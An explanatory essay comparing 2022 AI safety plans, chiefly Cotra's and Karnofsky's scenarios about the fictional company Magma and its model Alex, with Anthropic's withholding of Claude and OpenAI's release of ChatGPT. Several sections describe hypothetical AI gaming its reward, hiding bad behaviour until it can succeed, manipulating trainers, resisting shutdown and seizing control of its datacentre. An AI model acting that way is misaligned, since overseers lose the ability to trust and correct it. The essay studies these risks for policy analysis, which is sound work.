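# Mass public deployment of AI models compared with the cautious internal use pictured in 2022 AI safety plans

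## What the 2022 plans said about deployment

Deployment is the stage at which an AI model starts to do real work for somebody, as opposed to sitting in training or under test. A model on its way to the public can pass through these steps:

1. Testing. The developer's staff, and sometimes outside specialists, look for faults and dangerous abilities. Nobody relies on the model's output yet.
2. Internal deployment. Employees of the company that built the model use it for real work, such as writing code or running experiments.
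3. Restricted release. Chosen outside organisations get access and the general public does not.
4. A paid programming interface. Any developer who signs up can build the model into other software.
5. A mass-market app. Anyone with a browser or a phone can use the model, often for free.

The programming interface and the app both count as public deployment. Companies skip steps or take several at once, and a model can stay at any step permanently.

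In the middle of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, few people outside the technology industry had used a large language model. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, a text-writing model from 2020, through a programming interface, and GitHub had just begun selling Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on an OpenAI model, to the general public. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, had a waiting list. Google had described PaLM, a larger language model, in a paper that April but had not released it.

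By 2022, some people who worried about much stronger AI systems were writing down how a careful company should handle one. They focused on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring a qualitatively different future, chiefly by speeding up science and technology. *AI Strategy Nearcasting*, published in August 2022 by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained that planning for it was difficult because an action that helps on one theory of how events will go can do harm on another. A careful company should hurry if the main danger is that the wrong people build transformative AI first, but slow down and make agreements if the main danger is that everybody hurries. To get around this, Karnofsky proposed the nearcast, an attempt to answer strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming that it arrives soon, in a world much like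 today's. A nearcast is not a prediction, and one reader objected even to the name, arguing that "nowcasting" in weather and elections has a track record and regular feedback, which imagined scenarios lack.

### Magma and Alex

The company in these plans is fictional. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, introduced it in July 2022 under the name Magma. Cotra worked under Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, and he took the company over for his own scenarios a month later. In her story Magma trains one large model, Alex, to do the work of research scientists, and then runs many copies of it. She wanted to see plainly what follows if nobody makes a special effort to stop AI systems from seizing power, so she fixed three assumptions:

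- Under the "racing forward" assumption, AI companies train the most powerful models they can, and they do not pause before the point at which those models could defeat all of humanity.
- Her second assumption concerns a training method, human feedback on diverse tasks, which rewards one big neural network for doing well at a great many tasks, largely as people judge the results. She assumes that this method, with a larger model and harder tasks, eventually yields systems that can advance science on their own.
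- Under the "naive safety effort" assumption, companies put real work into everyday good behaviour and take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

If all three hold, Cotra argued, a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is more likely than not. She did not claim that they do. She thought the training assumption was plausible enough to examine closely, and she treated the other two as starting points for discussion. But she suspected that the racing assumption might prove accurate, because somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, would try to build such systems, and everyone else would feel some pressure to get there first. The naive safety effort assumption could then become accurate too, because the least careful companies would be in front.

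Magma trains Alex in three stages. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate what a person at a computer would do. The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which each attempt receives a numerical reward and training strengthens the behavior that earned the most. Alex takes in an image of a screen and outputs keystrokes. Its tasks range from mathematics puzzles and poker to software and business advice. Throughout this training, Alex is in what Cotra calls the lab setting. It stays on Magma's servers, uses downloaded copies of parts of the internet when a task needs them, and cannot interact freely with the outside world. Engineers can shut it down or go back to an older version.

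Cotra argued that the trouble begins in the lab, although it does little damage there. Human judges make systematic mistakes. Wherever a judge believes something false, or overrates work that only looks thorough, a model that exploits the mistake earns more reward than an honest one. Cotra called this strategy "playing the training game". The model behaves well as far as the judges can tell, but departs from what they want whenever that earns more reward. She thought Alex would know enough to do this because people would teach it about its own situation, and because a model that can do AI research has to understand how training works. Better judges and harder tests leave fewer mistakes to exploit, but even if Magma eliminated them all, honesty would only earn as much reward as playing the training game.

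In the deployment phase, Magma connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to the internet and sets them to research that matters for its profits, such as chips, robots and software for training AI. Better chips make room for more copies, revenue buys more hardware, and the copies' own AI research makes each copy more capable, so decades of innovation happen within months. Magma's researchers become like someone from 1700 trying to follow a speeded-up film of everything that has happened since. They can no longer judge single decisions, so they base rewards on crude signals such as whether profits are rising. A coup would then bring Alex more reward than continued good behaviour, since whoever controls the datacentre can set the reward. Cotra thought most other goals that training might have given Alex would also favour a coup.

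In Cotra's story, Magma sets the tasks for its model, Alex. Software, chip designs, orders for synthetic DNA, emails and financial transactions leave the datacentre, and customers buy improved products, but the public does not use Alex directly. Cotra's "deployment" is closer to what reports in 2025 commonly called internal deployment, with an internet connection, than to a product launch. The danger she described does not depend on public access to the model.

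### Safe enough to sell

Cotra distinguished two things people mean by "safety". One is how a model behaves in day-to-day situations, such as whether it insults people, encourages self-harm or extremism, or deletes an entire codebase by mistake. The other is what the model would do if it had a real chance to take control.

Cotra expected ordinary methods to deal with the first. Magma's researchers notice a bad behaviour, create situations likely to trigger it, penalise the model when it occurs, and then check on fresh examples whether it has stopped. Companies already did this in 2022 to improve commercial products. Cotra thought this would carry over to a model like Alex, and that Alex would eventually pass every test its makers could devise.

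That success worried her because fixing day-to-day faults removes the commercial and political obstacles to selling a model without reducing the risk of takeover. A company that sincerely cared about safety in general, but had no particular worry about an AI coup, would then feel that releasing Alex was the responsible thing to do. Customers who would leave a rude chatbot have no way of seeing what a polite one would do in circumstances that have never arisen.

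Warning signs would not necessarily help. Suppose Magma catches Alex getting round a security measure and gives it a large penalty. The penalty discourages only attempts that people can detect and punish afterwards, so the training favours waiting for a chance to succeed before anyone can respond. A model that has learned to wait would produce the same record as one that has become safe, with fewer and fewer incidents over time. Cotra expected the two camps in the debate to cite that record against each other for years. She knew of no experiment that would settle the debate to both sides' satisfaction, since nobody can safely stage a situation in which human civilisation is really vulnerable.

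This is an argument rather than a finding, and Cotra said she was not confident in it. The bad behaviour that researchers had seen in models by 2022 was mostly harmless and easy to correct. Her argument depends on whether training tends to produce models that play the training game rather than models that are simply helpful. Some of the people she had spoken to thought that honesty or obedience might be especially simple and natural for a network to learn. She was not persuaded, and thought it brittle to bet that a method strong enough to produce Alex would fail in just the way that suits us. Selling models early and fixing what goes wrong is a reasonable way to learn how to make them safe if those people are right, but it creates unfounded confidence in their safety if Cotra is right.

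### The caveat about lab and deployment

Cotra called the Alex scenario in her essay "not my mainline picture". She put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5 percent, and thought the scenario more likely the sooner it arrived. But she mainly expected slower progress, with different models specialising in different work and "no real line between 'deploying today's model' and 'training tomorrow's model'". The best systems at the time of transformative AI would build on many years of training through the experience of deployed predecessors.

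Cotra expected years of AI products before anything like Alex. She drew a sharp line between lab and deployment because it made her argument easier to explain, and she thought the argument would hold without it. But the picture of a company keeping its model secret until a release date it chooses may not hold without that line.

### Action risk and inaction risk

Cotra left it to Karnofsky to discuss what to do about this. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky 2022), published on 29 August 2022, kept Magma but dropped the assumption that it makes only a naive safety effort. In this version, Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year. It also has more than six months, but less than two years, to take special measures before there is much chance of anyone else deploying something similar.

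Magma then faces two risks. Action risk is the danger that its own systems cause the catastrophe because it trained them to pursue an unintended goal without noticing. A company runs this risk even if it uses such systems to make money or cure cancer, and Karnofsky thought that free access to the internet might be all a misaligned system needed to cause a catastrophe. Inaction risk is the danger that Magma holds back and a less careful company causes the catastrophe instead. Magma aims to keep both risks low. The part of the post most relevant to who gets to use a model is Karnofsky's list of jobs for the first powerful systems that Magma has some reason to trust.

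Karnofsky would first use Magma's AI systems to reduce action risk by doing alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Better methods would let Magma build stronger systems safely, and sharing them with competitors would reduce inaction risk as well. For defence, trustworthy systems could find and patch the security holes that misaligned ones would exploit, and Magma could give companies and governments tools to watch for dangerous activity. Karnofsky also counted ordinary economic competition as a defence, because a misaligned system would find it harder to gain money and influence in an economy where aligned systems already do most of the profitable work.

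For coordination, AI systems could help design monitoring that reveals risky projects without giving away trade secrets, and help produce demonstrations of the danger that would convince sceptics. They could also act as advisers, for instance by working out a proposal for global governance and the arguments for it. He added a more alarming category, powerful technologies, including military ones, that a government could use to enforce an agreement, and said it raised many concerns of its own.

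A company can use AI internally for alignment research and advice, but defending against unsafe AI requires deployment outside the company. Karnofsky wrote of aligned systems "deployed widely throughout the economy", and he thought it crucial that the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, be at least as powerful in total as the unsafe ones. This gives a careful company a reason to sell a lot of AI once it trusts its systems.

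### What Magma does before it trusts its systems

Most of the August post is about getting to that point. Karnofsky wanted Magma to restrict what its systems could reach during training, possibly with no direct internet access. He preferred asking an AI for a clear guide to building a technology, which people and other AI systems could check, over telling it to build the technology. He also wanted Magma to audit pieces of AI-written code that had already passed its normal checks, spending a hundred times the usual effort on each.

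One proposed test has an unusual design. Magma puts an AI system in a virtual environment where it could seize control, and commits 10 million dollars to running that environment and then shutting it down, whatever the AI does. No penalty follows. If training has gone wrong and the system wants control, it has little reason to wait, and Magma gets its warning. (The test only makes sense for a system too weak to escape altogether.)

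Karnofsky also wanted Magma to move "cautiously and iteratively", increasing capability in steps. At each step, Magma should avoid having an untrusted system that is vastly more powerful than the older systems it understands and uses to supervise the new one. It might therefore limit an AI's ability to build its own successors whenever it could not be sure of supervising them. "Iterative" later became the word for releasing successive models early to the public, but Karnofsky's use of it set no rule about how many people use the model at each step.

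He argued that Magma would benefit from putting more into careful training, testing and security than the commercial wish for a useful product could easily justify. A company that followed a policy of "deploy when it's useful" might not think hard about how a system behaves in circumstances quite unlike its training, where he thought the danger lay. Some precautions also take time that extra effort cannot shorten. He gave the example of a secure operating system, which takes much longer to write than a patch for a particular security hole.

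He closed by saying he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in this scenario under 10 percent or over 90 percent. His reasons for optimism included the small number of leading AI companies and a "solid hope" that all of them would invest heavily in safety and "accept significant deployment delays". But he could easily imagine at least one major company not doing so. He also thought a few high-profile accidents short of catastrophe could make companies and regulators much more careful.

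### The three phases

Later in 2022, Karnofsky published a companion piece on deployment that adds a second fictional actor, an international AI agency, which could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body. The agency tracks transformative AI projects and works to censure or shut down dangerous ones. Karnofsky assumed that Magma and the agency both mean well and trust each other, and he admitted that this was rosy. He also made clear that Magma's lead of six months to two years is not the length of the story, much of which Magma spends trying to stay ahead.

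In Phase 1 no AI system is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma may not have built a transformative system, or may have built one that it does not dare to deploy. It works mainly on alignment. It also protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and guards against its own systems in case they are not yet safe. It seeks deals with competitors, including mergers, to reduce the pressure to race. And it shares information that helps everyone be careful, such as evidence that misalignment is real and which safety methods work.

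Phase 2 starts when Magma has systems that are both powerful and trustworthy, while less careful developers remain a threat. Karnofsky pictured Magma starting to offer products in this phase, either for money or for free. Some would find and patch security holes. Others would serve a range of other economic uses, which would make it harder for developers of unsafe systems to make money. Magma would work with both governments and ordinary customers. Karnofsky suggested that some products might go only to countries that let the agency monitor AI projects on their territory. He also thought people had neglected the problem of misuse, and suggested that how much a system helps could depend on who is asking, much as a background check decides which weapons a person may buy.

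In Phase 3, the chance of a world run by misaligned AI has fallen very low. Many people and organisations use advanced AI, and the remaining dangers come from people, above all governments or groups that use the technology to seize power.

The hope behind the sequence is that careful developers will deploy powerful, safe systems before anyone else can deploy comparable ones. Because people see those systems as safe, they will spread widely and attract resources, and the developers will stay ahead by using them for further research. Karnofsky gave reasons why this might fail. Safety methods that work at first may stop working on stronger systems. A few dangerous systems might do catastrophic damage even when safe ones heavily outnumber them. Careless developers might also spend more and pull ahead. For those cases, he contemplated governments suppressing dangerous AI projects worldwide, by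 force if necessary. As a last resort, he contemplated Magma deploying a system that it knew might be misaligned because the alternatives looked worse.

### Secrecy, hype and the market

Two recommendations in the companion piece bear closely on what AI companies did in the following years.

Karnofsky called for selective information sharing. He thought a company could freely spread information that mostly makes AI safer, but other information mostly makes AI more powerful, and a good deal does both, since evidence that a system is dangerous is often also evidence of how capable it is. He wanted Magma to share information that does both with careful competitors without publishing it, and he said companies should already be preparing the legal arrangements for that. He also wanted internal rules to limit the spread of news about new capabilities, especially exciting ones, because excitement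 could draw careless newcomers into the field. This is the closest he came to arguing against showing a striking model to the public, and his concern was how other developers would respond rather than harm to the model's users.

He also argued that the field needed something to counteract normal market forces. Companies that think only about commercial success and race to release the most impressive product could end up with systems that are safe enough to sell but catastrophic later. That distinction is Cotra's, and he added the effect of competition. Each company that hurries makes it harder for the others to be careful, because careful companies fall behind. Without a strong international agency, he thought, AI companies might have to do a lot of unusual things to avoid a commercial race. He contrasted his view with the idea that companies should develop exciting applications as fast as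 possible and deploy them as widely as possible.

But he also wanted the careful companies to have the most advanced systems, which takes money and talent. He compared their position to walking a tightrope between staying at the cutting edge and investing in safety work that does little to keep them there. He mostly left open, in his two posts, how a company would pay for such systems while forgoing the usual commercial rewards.

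### How far "internal use first" is in the texts

Readers sometimes summarize the 2022 plans, about half correctly, as "use the model mainly inside the company, then widen access gradually".

The 2022 plans contain several parts of the cautious internal use picture. In Cotra's scenario, the company Magma keeps its model, Alex, on its own servers until Alex passes its tests. In Karnofsky's, Magma does not deploy a transformative system while it doubts the system's alignment. It accepts delay, guards the weights, avoids publicizing exciting capabilities, and uses early systems to help make later ones safe. Together, these measures describe a company whose best model is used mostly by its own staff, at least for a while.

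Neither writer, however, proposed a schedule for extending access from employees to partners to the public. Karnofsky's phases depend on how far Magma trusts its systems and how much danger other developers still pose. Once Magma trusts its systems enough, wide distribution is part of the defence, and a slow release would weaken that defence because the safe systems need to be out in the economy before the unsafe ones arrive. He pictured a gradual increase in capability much more than a gradual expansion of customer access.

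The summary also doesn't make clear which models the plans cover. Magma's precautions are for transformative AI, or something close to it. Karnofsky did not say that a company should withhold a system like GPT-3, or even a much better one. Releasing a chatbot to millions of people therefore doesn't directly breach the plan if the chatbot is far from transformative. The release still affects the plan indirectly, through the race and new competitors that its success may bring and the habits a company forms when its income depends on the next release.

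### Commercial use in the later stories

Karnofsky's failure story of January 2023, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, shows what he expected early commercial AI to look like. In the story, companies use AI systems for lucrative but not world-changing work a few years before transformative AI. He thought the uses were very hard to predict, so he used customer service as a simple example. The systems give false information about products, advise customers on illegal activities, or say offensive things. Some also refuse to answer reasonable questions because their makers have penalised mistakes too heavily. The companies train these faults away. Some observers celebrate and conclude that "the market takes care of it", reasoning that nobody can sell a product that misbehaves.

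He said the story up to this point was pretty similar to what was already going on. In the story, the harm comes from the lesson people take from the customer-service systems. He did not treat the systems as dangerous in themselves, and called the idea of them trying to defeat humanity silly.

Later in the story, AI systems write papers about AI almost without help and design better chips. They are also useful for safety research, but that work remains a niche with far less attention and money. Companies give their systems open-ended commands, such as to design a car that outsells the current ones. Incidents follow in which AI systems fake data to make their own algorithms look better, break into bank accounts, and emotionally manipulate the people who train them. The companies respond as they did to the rude chatbots, and the incidents become rarer.

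Two people in the industry then argue about what to do next. One is afraid of building an even bigger system and licensing it to all the existing customers, including military and financial ones. The other worries that competitors will reach the market first, and shows a chart of falling incident numbers. The first replies that the numbers would also fall if the systems were getting better at not being caught, and that the company's own specialists still cannot explain why one of its models once stole money. In Cotra's scenario, Magma decides when to deploy Alex outside the company, but in this story customers are already waiting when the dangerous model is ready, and holding it back means disappointing them.

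Karnofsky also wrote two success stories, one with relatively gradual growth in AI capability and one with a more sudden jump. Both depend on a leading AI company and an organisation for standards and monitoring making many good choices. In a further essay he argued that the world might avoid a takeover even without so many good choices. Aligning systems of roughly human ability might be easy. If so, aligned systems throughout the economy could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and make it hard for them to gain a foothold. He did not offer this as a reason to relax, and he thought it just as plausible that alignment at that level would be extremely hard. But the argument gives mass deployment a larger and more helpful role than it has in the story of Alex.

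### A reply that put numbers on Magma's chances

Two readers answered the August post at length and separately estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe. One put it at 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 50, and the other at 56 percent, with a range of 42 to 78. Each was 90 percent confident that their estimate would settle within their range after a few months of full-time thought. Their summary's figure of 10 to 78 percent spans both ranges. The estimates are considered guesses and apply only within the nearcast, where Magma is fairly careful and has its lead. The more pessimistic reader said the number might be much lower without those conditions.

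Part of their disagreement with Karnofsky concerns how Magma would come to trust its systems. He had written that even a small increase in the odds of catching deception could make it much less rewarding. They answered that the overseers also have to know how often they catch it. Suppose Magma believes it catches half of some class of bad actions, and doubles the penalty to compensate. If it really catches one in twenty, the penalty should have been twenty times the normal one, so Magma has set it ten times too low. Magma also cannot make every penalty enormous, because overseers sometimes punish good behaviour by mistake, and a system that faces huge penalties for harmless actions may do nothing useful. This is a serious problem for the phases, because everything Magma sells in Phase 2 depends on its judgement at the end of Phase 1 that its systems can be trusted.

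The reply also questioned whether the leading company should be the one to deploy. Luck plays a part in alignment, so the firm that spends most on safety may not end up with the safest model. If one firm starts with a 10 percent chance of a fully aligned system and a rival with 4 percent, the two readers reckoned that testing would push the first firm's estimate below 4 percent in more than half of cases. It should then prefer that the rival deploy. The readers expected the prestige of deploying to be hard to resist, and they wanted leading companies to agree in advance to deploy whichever system proved most aligned, no matter who had built it.

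They also had doubts about the lead of six months to two years that Karnofsky assumed in the nearcast. AI companies may have more than two years if they can cooperate, or less than six months if they compete and steal from one another. Karnofsky's range could therefore be the least likely case.

### What the plans assumed

Later events can test the plans on four points:

- On access, they assumed that while a company still doubts whether its most powerful model is aligned, the people who use that model are its own staff and testers, with perhaps a few trusted outsiders. A company that sells each new model to the public about as soon as its employees have it does not fit, if the model is anywhere near transformative.
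- On money, they assumed that a leading company can afford to wait. Karnofsky's Magma earns goodwill and resources from safe products in Phase 2, and he did not say who covers the costs of Phase 1. A company that needs income from its newest model in order to train the next one has much less room for delay.
- On time, they assumed a lead of between six months and two years over anyone who could deploy something comparable, and a company that knows it has this lead.
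- On use, Karnofsky's plan had the first trusted powerful systems working largely on alignment research, security, coordination and advice. Cotra's scenario and the failure story have them working mainly on faster chips, better AI and higher profits.

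## Two decisions in 2022: Anthropic keeps Claude in-house and OpenAI releases ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022, while Cotra and Karnofsky were publishing their scenarios about Magma, two real companies in San Francisco were deciding what to do with new language models. Anthropic, a start-up of roughly 50 people founded the year before by former OpenAI staff, kept its chatbot, Claude, in-house. OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public that November. Neither model was close to transformative, so the precautions meant for Magma did not strictly apply. But both companies faced a small version of Magma's choice, and both employed people who took the dangers of advanced AI seriously.

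### Why Anthropic held Claude back

Anthropic gave its own account in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy essay published on 8 March. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to prioritize safety research over public release. Anthropic mentioned this in a passage about research that makes AI more capable. It generally did not publish such research, because it did not want to speed up the field, and it tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" even when it published nothing. A public chatbot is such a demonstration. Karnofsky had given Magma similar advice for much the same reason.

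Anthropic wanted a powerful model because it thought small ones were not enough for safety research. Some of the problems it feared might appear only in systems near human level. It also needed a large model for methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers against a written list of principles. And if large models were very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only people working with them could prove it. The company admitted that it faced a difficult trade-off. Its research must not hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the best ones. Keeping Claude in-house let Anthropic have the model without starting a commercial contest over it.

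Later accounts give fear of a race as the main reason Anthropic held Claude back. *Inside Anthropic*, Billy Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, decided in the summer of 2022 to continue internal safety testing because he did not want to set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. On an Indian podcast in February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had worried that a release "would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

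Amodei gave these explanations after ChatGPT had started the race, and hindsight may have made them neater. But some evidence predates ChatGPT's release. In a paper from early 2022, Anthropic's researchers warned that profit and prestige would push companies to deploy large models while still very unsure what the models could do.

Anthropic may also have had a more practical reason for holding Claude back. According to Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), an automated summary of an interview with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, the company did so partly because it was unsure of the effect on society and partly because it did not yet have good enough infrastructure to serve the model publicly. In mid-2022, its only Claude product was a bot inside Slack, the workplace chat program. An automated summary is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible for a company of Anthropic's size at the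 time.

### What changed, and what the delay cost

Anthropic released Claude because of what other companies had done. In March 2023 it wrote that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap had narrowed between the model and "the public state of the art", meaning the best model available to the public. Amodei said more bluntly on a podcast in 2026 that Anthropic waited until somebody else released a chatbot, concluded that the arms race had started, and then felt free to release its own. The Indian news outlet NDTV, in its report on the podcast, dated the launch of Claude 1 to March 2023.

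In Karnofsky's plan, Magma releases a powerful system once the company has good reason to trust it. In these accounts, neither Anthropic nor Amodei tied Claude's release to anything the company had learned from its safety research. Amodei described the situation in 2022 as a "one-time overhang", in which a few companies could see how powerful the new models were but the public could not. Once one company had shown the public, the others gained nothing by holding back. If that is right, the first company to release a model determines when the others stop holding back.

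Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and thought Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting. He said the world probably gained a few months as a result. Perrigo estimated in 2024 that the decision had likely cost the company billions of dollars, and noted that a race began anyway. Amodei told him he suspected the decision was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

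Perrigo placed ChatGPT's launch some three months after Amodei's decision, so withholding Claude delayed the public contest by at most about three months. Counting from the spring, when Anthropic said it trained the model, the delay might have been as long as eight months. Amodei did not say how anyone used the extra time.

How much Anthropic lost by keeping Claude in-house is harder to judge, because it depends on how many customers Claude would have won in 2022. If Brown's reported remark about infrastructure is accurate, Anthropic could not have served very many. According to the same summary of his interview, the company found clear demand for its product only with Claude 3.5, a 2024 model that was strong at writing code. After ChatGPT's success, Anthropic turned mainly to business customers, a choice that Stellar Moments, an undated profile of the company, explained by the value businesses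 place on reliability. Anthropic plausibly lost a consumer lead, but TIME's figure of billions is a guess.

Many people in the AI safety community saw Anthropic's decision to keep Claude in-house as a sign that the company would put safety over money and acclaim, and they trusted Amodei's warnings more because of it. Karnofsky had left open the question of who would fund a careful company while it waited, and in Anthropic's case investors did. One of them was the cryptocurrency firm FTX, which invested 500 million dollars and then collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT came out.

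### A research preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as what it called a research preview. It made the chatbot free during the preview and said it wanted to learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022).

OpenAI adapted ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022. First, people wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Other trainers then ranked several possible replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores replies. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards replies with high scores. This was an early and much smaller form of the training that Cotra assumed for Alex, and a mild form of the problem she described with human judges was already visible. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because its trainers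 preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

Developers could already pay for models of similar ability. VentureBeat's launch-day article *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* described ChatGPT as a sibling of davinci-003, another new GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback and offered through its API. A developer could have built a fairly good chatbot with davinci-003.

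Training on dialogue improved the model in some ways. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, an older model, replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. It could also answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes. But the bigger change for most people was that they could make an account on a web page and start typing. They no longer needed to write code, pay, or know how to phrase a prompt so that a text-completion model would continue it usefully.

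By the end of November 2022, at least four companies or laboratories had a capable chatbot, but only OpenAI had opened one to the general public. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* compared ChatGPT with Google's LaMDA, which one Google researcher had come to believe was sentient, and with Sparrow, from Google's sister company DeepMind. Sparrow could search the internet to check its answers, which ChatGPT could not do.

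OpenAI released ChatGPT partly to get feedback from users. It asked them to report harmful answers, especially ones that came up in ordinary use, and mistakes by the filter that blocked unsafe content. A feedback contest offered prizes of up to 500 dollars in credit. Capital Brief's *From accident to US$86 billion startup*, published a year later, said that the company also wanted to make the public gradually aware of how advanced AI had become. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman said he had also wanted the company to practise running a public chatbot before it released GPT-4, a much stronger model that was already waiting for release.

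Deploying ChatGPT was harder than Brockman expected. He recalled that every system that could break did. For a while the login page was the bottleneck, and engineers hurried to move faster code from the research side of the company into the product.

The earliest public figure for ChatGPT's growth comes from a report in The Atlantic, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two of the later figures at the company's developer conferences.

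| Period | Users | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| First five days | 1 million | Brockman, in the report that Willison quoted |
| First two months | 100 million | Stellar Moments |
| November 2023 | 100 million a week | Altman |
| October 2025 | More than 800 million a week | Altman |
| September 2026 | About a billion | Brockman, to Stratechery |

These figures do not all measure the same thing, which is why ChatGPT seems not to have grown between early 2023 and that November. The two-month figure comes from an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS of how many people used ChatGPT at least once in January 2023. Altman counted only people who used it in a given week, which is a stricter test. Brockman gave his billion as a round number in conversation, and added that perhaps a third of Americans used ChatGPT every week.

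### The months GPT-4 spent in testing

While ChatGPT spread, OpenAI's staff already had a better model, GPT-4. Brockman told Stratechery that it had finished training "in August or so" of 2022. OpenAI released it in mid-March 2023, about seven months later, though Brockman called the delay six months. Until then there was a wide internal-public gap, meaning the difference between the best model a company uses itself and the best one the public can use. Brockman said that once a new model exists, "All we see is just flaws in the previous one," and people inside OpenAI could hardly bear to use GPT-3.5 while the public was amazed by it.

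OpenAI spent part of the delay testing GPT-4 and reported the results in a system card, a document describing a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. More than 50 outside specialists, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to get harmful help out of early versions, and OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested for something closer to Cotra's worry. Its staff let early versions run code and try tasks in the outside world, and looked for signs that the model could copy itself, gather money or computing power, and avoid being switched off. They found it ineffective at this. They had not tested the final version, and a weak model's failure is little evidence of how a strong one would behave. Still, OpenAI had arranged a test of Cotra's second kind of safety before a mass release.

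GPT-4 is a fair example of a developer keeping its best model back for months while outsiders looked for dangers. Brockman also described the wait as a chance to get the infrastructure ready, so safety was not the only reason for it. The public had some access before the official launch, because Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 for some weeks. At launch, OpenAI extended access from testers and partners to paying ChatGPT subscribers in a single day.

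### The case for iterative deployment

Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successive models early and publicly so that the company and society learn from their use. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as the latest step in that policy when it announced the chatbot. Altman explained the reasoning at greater length in a February 2023 essay about how the company was preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which OpenAI means AI systems generally smarter than humans.

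The simplest argument for public release is that it reveals faults. A company can only test for problems it has thought of, and ChatGPT's users would use it in ways nobody at OpenAI had imagined. OpenAI hoped they would tell it about "issues that we are not already aware of", and said that lessons from GPT-3 and from Codex, its code-writing model, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards. The one result it gave was a substantial reduction in harmful and untruthful answers, which it credited to training on human feedback.

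Altman's essay also argued that people, governments and institutions need time to understand what AI can do. He thought they would learn this best by using it and seeing its benefits and drawbacks for themselves. They could then adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were still fairly low. A company that worked in secret until it had something transformative would not give them that chance. Altman concluded that a gradual transition to a world with AGI would be better than a sudden one, and that releasing each model as it came was the way to bring about the gradual one.

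Amodei's own account supports this, although his company had made the opposite choice. He said on Nikhil Kamath's podcast in 2026, according to The Singju Post's transcript, that public awareness of the risks had gone worse than he expected. Awareness had at least begun, though. Perrigo credited ChatGPT with alerting regulators to a worry that Amodei had held for years, and in July 2023 Amodei told US senators that AI systems capable of large-scale destruction might exist as soon as 2025. That hearing seems unlikely to have happened without a product the senators had heard of.

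The argument about faults is weaker for the dangers that concerned Cotra and Karnofsky, because users find the faults that current models have, in situations that users get into. Anthropic warned in 2023 that some problems might only appear once AI systems understand their place in the world or can successfully deceive people. It added that, until very powerful systems exist, a world where AI safety is practically unsolvable might look just like one where it is easy. If so, years of smooth releases are poor evidence that the next one is safe. Anthropic concluded that companies should keep assuming the worst case was possible until they had good evidence against it, not that they should release nothing.

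ChatGPT was a "small step" in ability from the models OpenAI already sold, but the number of people exposed to it jumped from about 200 paid testers to a million users in five days. OpenAI did not plan that. Its policy of iterative deployment allowed it, however, because the policy limits how much stronger each model is than the last but not how many people get it at once. A fault in a product with that many users reaches many of them before anyone reports it.

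### The objection that release speeds up the race

Investors and competitors also learn from every successful release that there is money to be made. Karnofsky had warned about this in his 2022 companion piece, and after ChatGPT others made the same complaint about actual companies. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two supposedly safety-minded developers, seemed to be speeding up both hype and progress by racing each other, and called this frightening. An Anthropic employee had told the commenter that the company meant to stay near the front of the field but not at the very front. Anthropic's public results did not fit that aim for long. By Perrigo's account, Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable publicly available model when it came out in March 2024.

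In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the company's essay, Andy Matuschak thought the essay had ignored the central issue. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to go faster, and that if Anthropic claimed it would resist them, it needed to explain how.

Amodei compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent. Similarly, a company that releases a chatbot gains customers whether or not its rival holds back. He says he wants to change the incentives so that companies no longer face this choice.

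The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma fits 2022 only loosely, because both prisoners in the usual version know the rules of the game, while OpenAI had no way to see that Anthropic was holding Claude back on purpose. According to the Atlantic report, OpenAI's executives had heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and they hurried to launch ChatGPT because they did not want to be second. Brockman's account of his own motives does not mention this, but both accounts could be true. If the rumours did matter, Anthropic's secrecy failed, because OpenAI learned that the model existed but not that Anthropic had decided to wait. Karnofsky had wanted careful developers to share sensitive information with each other privately, which might have helped here.

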